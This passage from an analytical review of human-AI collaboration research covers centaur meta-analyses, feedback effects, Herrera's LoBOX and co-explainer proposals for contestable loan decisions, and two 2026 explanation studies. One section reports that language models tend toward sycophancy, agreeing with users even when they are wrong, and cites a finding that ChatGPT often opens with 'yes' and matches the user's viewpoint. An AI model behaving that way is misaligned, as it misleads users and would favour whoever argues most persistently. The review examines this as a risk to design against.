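The centaur idea implies that a person and an AI together should do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference, and they suggest that researchers may want to give explanations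 less attention.

Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the model alone scored 73%, and people with the model scored 69%. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, the model again scored 73%, and people with the model scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model. This fits Herrera's emphasis on intuition, but it also means that a centaur works best when the human is the stronger partner.

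That may be less common with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the experiments and extract the data. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. In decision tasks, AI alone outperformed people alone. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the results allow the second comparison.

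This time, people improved more on what they could do alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is the broadest evidence in Herrera's favour, but it doesn't show that people relied on the AI more appropriately. If the AI is better at a task than the person, anything that makes the person accept more of its advice will tend to raise their score, even if some of that advice is wrong. The analysis is also exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in ways that affect the result.

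### Learning when the model is wrong

In the typical experiment from the 2024 meta-analysis, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice, and never learned which were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that such participants have little chance to find out when to believe the model. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only 10 that gave participants the correct answer after each decision.

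Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without this feedback, again measuring people with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. With explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31. With both, it was about 0.6 higher, at +0.3, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations. They infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

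The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 of the 370 results. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. But the finding is consistent with Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which the more useful explanation showed participants whether the model had been right on similar cases. The finding also gives some indirect support to Herrera's demand for engagement, but it suggests that thinking about an explanation isn't enough if people never find out whether the model was right.

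That could be a problem in the settings he cares about most. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from late or unreliable feedback. A radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result or never get it, and a bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

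## What role does Herrera propose for explanation?

Most of the experiments described so far gave people a fixed explanation that they could not question. Herrera now proposes that different people receive different explanations and be able to challenge them.

Herrera starts from the distinction between RED and BLUE explanations. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, took the colours partly from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it. RED explanations help developers find and fix a model's faults and have to be faithful to the model, while BLUE explanations are for users and the public and mainly have to be simple.

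Herrera adopted Biecek and Samek's distinction between RED and BLUE, but not the argument that came with it. They think that researchers have neglected RED explanations, and they would rather equip developers than rely on explanations for end users, who may be unwilling or unable to read them. They cite the 2023 survey that Herrera co-wrote, among others, as typical of the BLUE approach. Much of what he has proposed since then is still for people outside the development team.

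The distinction also carries a risk that a refused loan applicant, as a member of the public, could get a simpler but less accurate explanation than a developer would. Biecek and Samek are describing typical priorities, not setting rules, but an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs the real reasons at least as much as a developer does.

### A layer for each role

In *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, Herrera and Calderón turn the distinction into a procedure for institutions, which they call LoBOX. The name stands for "Lack of Belief: Opacity & eXplainability", although the 2026 paper expands it as "Local Boxes of Explainability". An institution first removes the opacity it can avoid. It then limits how people use any model that remains opaque, and relies on audits, appeals and human oversight to earn the public's trust. If complaints or audits reveal a problem, the institution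 returns to an earlier stage.

Each role gets its own layer of explanation. In the specialist-referral example, engineers check the model with SHAP and LIME, while patients get a summary of the factors that influenced their priority, with instructions for appealing. A committee of clinicians, lawyers and patient representatives audits the system and can recommend suspending it.

Herrera and Calderón compare this to vaccines, which people trust without understanding the biochemistry. The comparison is fair, but people have reason to trust vaccines because regulators demand trials and check the results. LoBOX needs an equally capable body to check the model. Herrera and Calderón acknowledge that trust in institutions is weak in many countries, and that LoBOX is a conceptual proposal that nobody has yet fully implemented.

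### Explain, feedback, update, govern

In *Co-Explainers*, Herrera and colleagues add a conversation to these layers. They define a co-explainer as an AI system that adapts its explanations to users' feedback and roles and to the institution's rules. The system works in a loop of four steps. One of the paper's two worked scenarios is a refused loan.

**Explain.** The system produces a first explanation, such as a set of SHAP scores, a counterfactual or a record of where the information came from. In the scenario, the applicant reads that her credit score is below the threshold of 650. She also sees changes that could reverse the decision, such as a higher income or less debt, and how often people with similar profiles have succeeded.

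**Feedback.** She can ask why she was refused, test other figures or dispute the result. If her credit score reflects a payment wrongly recorded as missed, she can upload a bank statement to prove she made it.

**Update.** The system treats her challenge as a request for evidence. It could show her which record contains the missed payment, report the model's confidence and send the case to a member of staff. It also logs the challenge and keeps the original refusal on file so that an auditor can later see what happened.

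**Govern.** The bank surrounds the model with dashboards, audit procedures and templates that set what each role can see:

| Role | What the person receives |
| --- | --- |
| Applicant | A reason in plain language, possible changes, approval odds for similar people and a way to appeal |
| Loan officer | The contribution of each input and the model's confidence |
| Auditor | Decision logs, data sources, consistency checks across cases, and a trace comparing decisions with anti-discrimination law and the bank's own fairness limits |
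| Regulator | Documents linking the decision to the relevant rules and reporting duties, and a log of changes to the model |

The regulator's row comes from the paper's general account of roles, because the loan scenario gives its "regulatory interface" to auditors.

This would help the applicant more than a list of scores, because she could do something about a mistake. But the first explanation has the same weakness as Herrera's earlier loan dialogue, since a neural network may not apply any threshold at 650. The suggested changes give more reason to doubt that it does, because if 650 were a strict cut-off, a higher income would not get her the loan unless it also raised her credit score. She could follow the advice and be refused again for the same reason.

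### What feedback may change

Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Herrera and colleagues cite an analysis of publicly shared conversations that found ChatGPT had a marked tendency to begin with "yes" or "correct" and to match the user's viewpoint. A sycophantic loan system would favour whoever argued most persistently.

They therefore say that a challenge should change the explanation and how the case is routed, but the system should not change its conclusion to suit the user. If the dispute is about values, such as whether a bank should consider someone's postcode at all, the system should state its assumptions, present reasoned alternatives and, where necessary, refer the question to someone with the authority to settle it.

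The bank can still overturn the refusal. If a member of staff checks new evidence and confirms that the applicant made the payment, the bank can correct her record and reconsider the loan. Her insistence that the decision is unfair is a reason to review the case, but it doesn't show that she will repay the loan.

Herrera and colleagues don't apply this restriction consistently. Elsewhere, co-explainers "adjust their behavior" to fit the values of the institutions and communities they serve. The loan system learns from accepted appeals, and in the other scenario, a radiology system prompts doctors who override it to give their reasons, then adjusts how it weighs similar cases later.

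They do allow a system to learn from feedback within limits set by governance and safety policies. An accepted appeal has at least been reviewed, although most will probably come from people with the time and confidence to appeal. A doctor's override is riskier to learn from, because a system that does so before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis will pick up her mistakes as well as her knowledge.

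### Fifty harms in six clusters

Herrera and colleagues want co-explainers to reduce the harm that AI does, so they list 50 harms and sort them into six clusters:

- epistemic integrity (10 harms), such as misinformation
- fairness and representation (6), such as biased loan decisions
- agency and autonomy (7), such as professionals losing their skills
- structural and sociotechnical harms (10), such as unemployment
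- security and safety (9), such as cyberattacks
- institutional and governance trust (8), such as inadequate appeals

They drew the harms from earlier taxonomies, policy frameworks and academic work, including only those that people's reliance on AI outputs could plausibly cause or worsen. They then sorted the harms into clusters by hand over several rounds. They describe the list as illustrative and the clusters as overlapping aids to design.

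Some entries don't seem to meet the criterion. Hardware waste, for example, does not depend on anyone following an AI's advice. The authors propose dashboards that show environmental impact, but a dashboard helps only if someone is prepared to act on it.

The sorting is also somewhat circular. The authors began with ways people and AI fail to work together, and when a harm fitted more than one cluster, they could place it according to what an interactive explanation would target. It is unsurprising, then, that interactive explanation has a use in every cluster. The clusters may help a designer decide what to build, but they are not evidence that the design would work.

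### Rating maturity

Herrera's 2024 paper includes a maturity framework for judging an organisation's progress with explanation. Its dimensions are practicality, governance and auditability. At a bank, these would mean asking whether loan officers can use the explanations, whether there is a policy on them, and whether an outsider could reconstruct why the bank refused a particular applicant.

The 2024 paper describes each of these dimensions in a paragraph and provides no scale. Muñoz-Ordóñez, Cobos and colleagues, including Herrera, add one in *A Maturity Model for Practical Explainability in Artificial Intelligence-Based Applications* (2025). Their model, MM4XAI-AE, has four levels: operational, justified, formalized and managed. It builds on Herrera's three dimensions but assesses technical foundations, structured design and human-centred explainability instead. These seem to be more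 about how a team designed a particular application than about the institution that uses it. A bank could have a well-designed explanation system and still ignore appeals, the sort of failure Herrera's governance dimension ought to catch.

Muñoz-Ordóñez and colleagues applied the model to thirteen published AI applications from different sectors and found them widely spread across the levels. They call this empirical validation, but it shows only that the model can distinguish between applications, which a useful scale must do, and not that higher-level explanations help people more. To test that, researchers would have to compare the ratings with results such as the number of mistakes users catch or wrong decisions corrected on appeal.

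### Secrecy and explanations for show

*Co-Explainers* is a position paper without experiments, and it says that only testing can show whether the idea works. It suggests comparing co-explainers with static explanations in controlled studies and following real deployments over time. Its proposed measures include how often appeals succeed, how often a challenge leads to a corrected error, and how long a case takes to reach a person.

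These are better tests than user satisfaction, which Herrera and colleagues also include, because false explanations can satisfy people too. But none of them replaces a check on faithfulness. The first step of the loop may use SHAP or LIME, so an applicant could spend several rounds discussing a score that misleads her about which input mattered. *Explainability in Context* (2025) proposes a multilevel framework with a separate technical level for fidelity between model and explanation. Herrera and colleagues place their loop mainly at the human-centred level of such a framework, so it depends on someone having already checked that the explanation is true of the model.

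Giving each role a different layer could also protect secrecy that an institution should give up. In *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, Herrera and Calderón count institutional secrecy as accidental opacity, which institutions should reduce. In the 2026 paper, the fourth step of the loop covers models that are "commercially infeasible" to disclose, including proprietary ones. A bank could keep a simple scoring formula confidential and offer applicants a conversation about it instead. Yet the same paper lists decisions based on sealed models and trade secrets among the harms, because people can't see the evidence against them.

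The authors reply that oversight can work without full disclosure. They want audit logs that nobody can alter, controls on who sees what, and reports whenever the model changes. This could work well if the auditors are independent and can examine the model itself, but it doesn't require the bank to justify its secrecy, although Herrera and Calderón said in 2025 that opacity must be justified. The fourth step would be stronger if it required the bank to show why applicants can't see the formula.

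An organisation could also use a co-explainer for show. Herrera and colleagues call this "impact washing" and give the example of revealing favourable explanations while hiding harmful practices. They warn that organisations could also shift responsibility onto users without giving them real recourse. For example, a bank might provide a chatbot that explains its decisions clearly but still reject every appeal.

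As protection, they suggest auditing how the system generates its explanations and checking that different roles receive consistent ones. The second check would be useful in their loan scenario, where an auditor could compare the 650 threshold in the applicant's explanation with the breakdown the loan officer sees, and test whether the model applies that threshold. They accept that no explanation system will be enough where institutions are corrupt, have bad incentives or face no enforcement.

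### Experiments on interactive explanation

Two studies from 2026 test parts of the idea, though neither tests the whole loop. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how people interpret explanations of a neural network's decisions about credit card limits. They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning, and found that they often read things into the explanations that weren't there. Four of them thought a SHAP score showed which way an input should change. One reasoned that inputs with negative scores were too low and needed to go up. In Herrera's loan example, debt has a score of −0.15, so by this logic the applicant should borrow more. Few people would make that mistake about debt, but it would be easier to make with an unfamiliar input.

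The participants then saw several explanations side by side and could ask a chatbot for more. Neither the side-by-side explanations nor the chatbot reliably corrected their misreadings. The chatbot answered the next question but did not tell them why they had misunderstood the first explanation.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can support an answer to the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and offers an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people. Some saw SHAP scores, and others saw an ICE curve, which shows how the output for one person changes as a single input varies. One group had only the explanation, another also had a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits, and a third had the full chatbot. People in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants.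 Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated, second explanation offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, answer in the explanation | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, answer not in the explanation | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
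| ICE, answer not in the explanation | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

This is good evidence that the right kind of conversation can improve people's understanding. The chatbot's users also did better on questions where "cannot tell" was the wrong answer, so it didn't simply teach them to give that answer more often. Some of the gain over the first group may come from extra practice, since the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study. Extra practice can't explain much of the difference between the two chatbots, because their users took about the same time.

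The online study had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so the finding that ordinary conversation fails rests on the nine interviews. The study also measured how well people understood an explanation, not whether they made better decisions or won appeals. Still, it suggests an improvement to the co-explainer loop. Herrera and colleagues already want the system to disclose its known limitations, and it should also tell the applicant when her question goes beyond what the current explanation can support.

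In the other study, some users could change the model itself. For *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) recruited 43 people through a university mailing list to work with models that predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each model's reasoning appeared as a tree of rules. One group could only read the rules, another could rewrite them, and a third could rewrite them with suggestions from the AI. The researchers gave everyone guidelines based on different data from the AI's training data, so that the participants' knowledge would conflict with the AI's.

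| | Read only | Rewritten | Rewritten with AI help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People correctly predicting the heart disease model's output, without seeing the rules | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| AI's accuracy on data like its training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on data like those behind the guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

People who rewrote the rules were much better at predicting what the AI would do, partly because it was now following their rules. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well they would understand a model they hadn't changed. Their edits also lowered the AI's accuracy by 19 percentage points on data like its training data. On data that matched the guidelines, the edited versions were more accurate on average, but the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant.

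The drop in accuracy supports the restriction on what feedback may change. It also suggests a risk in the radiology scenario, where doctors' overrides alter the model. When a doctor knows something missing from the training data, the system could improve by learning from her override, but the hospital would need confirmed diagnoses to distinguish these cases from those in which she was wrong.
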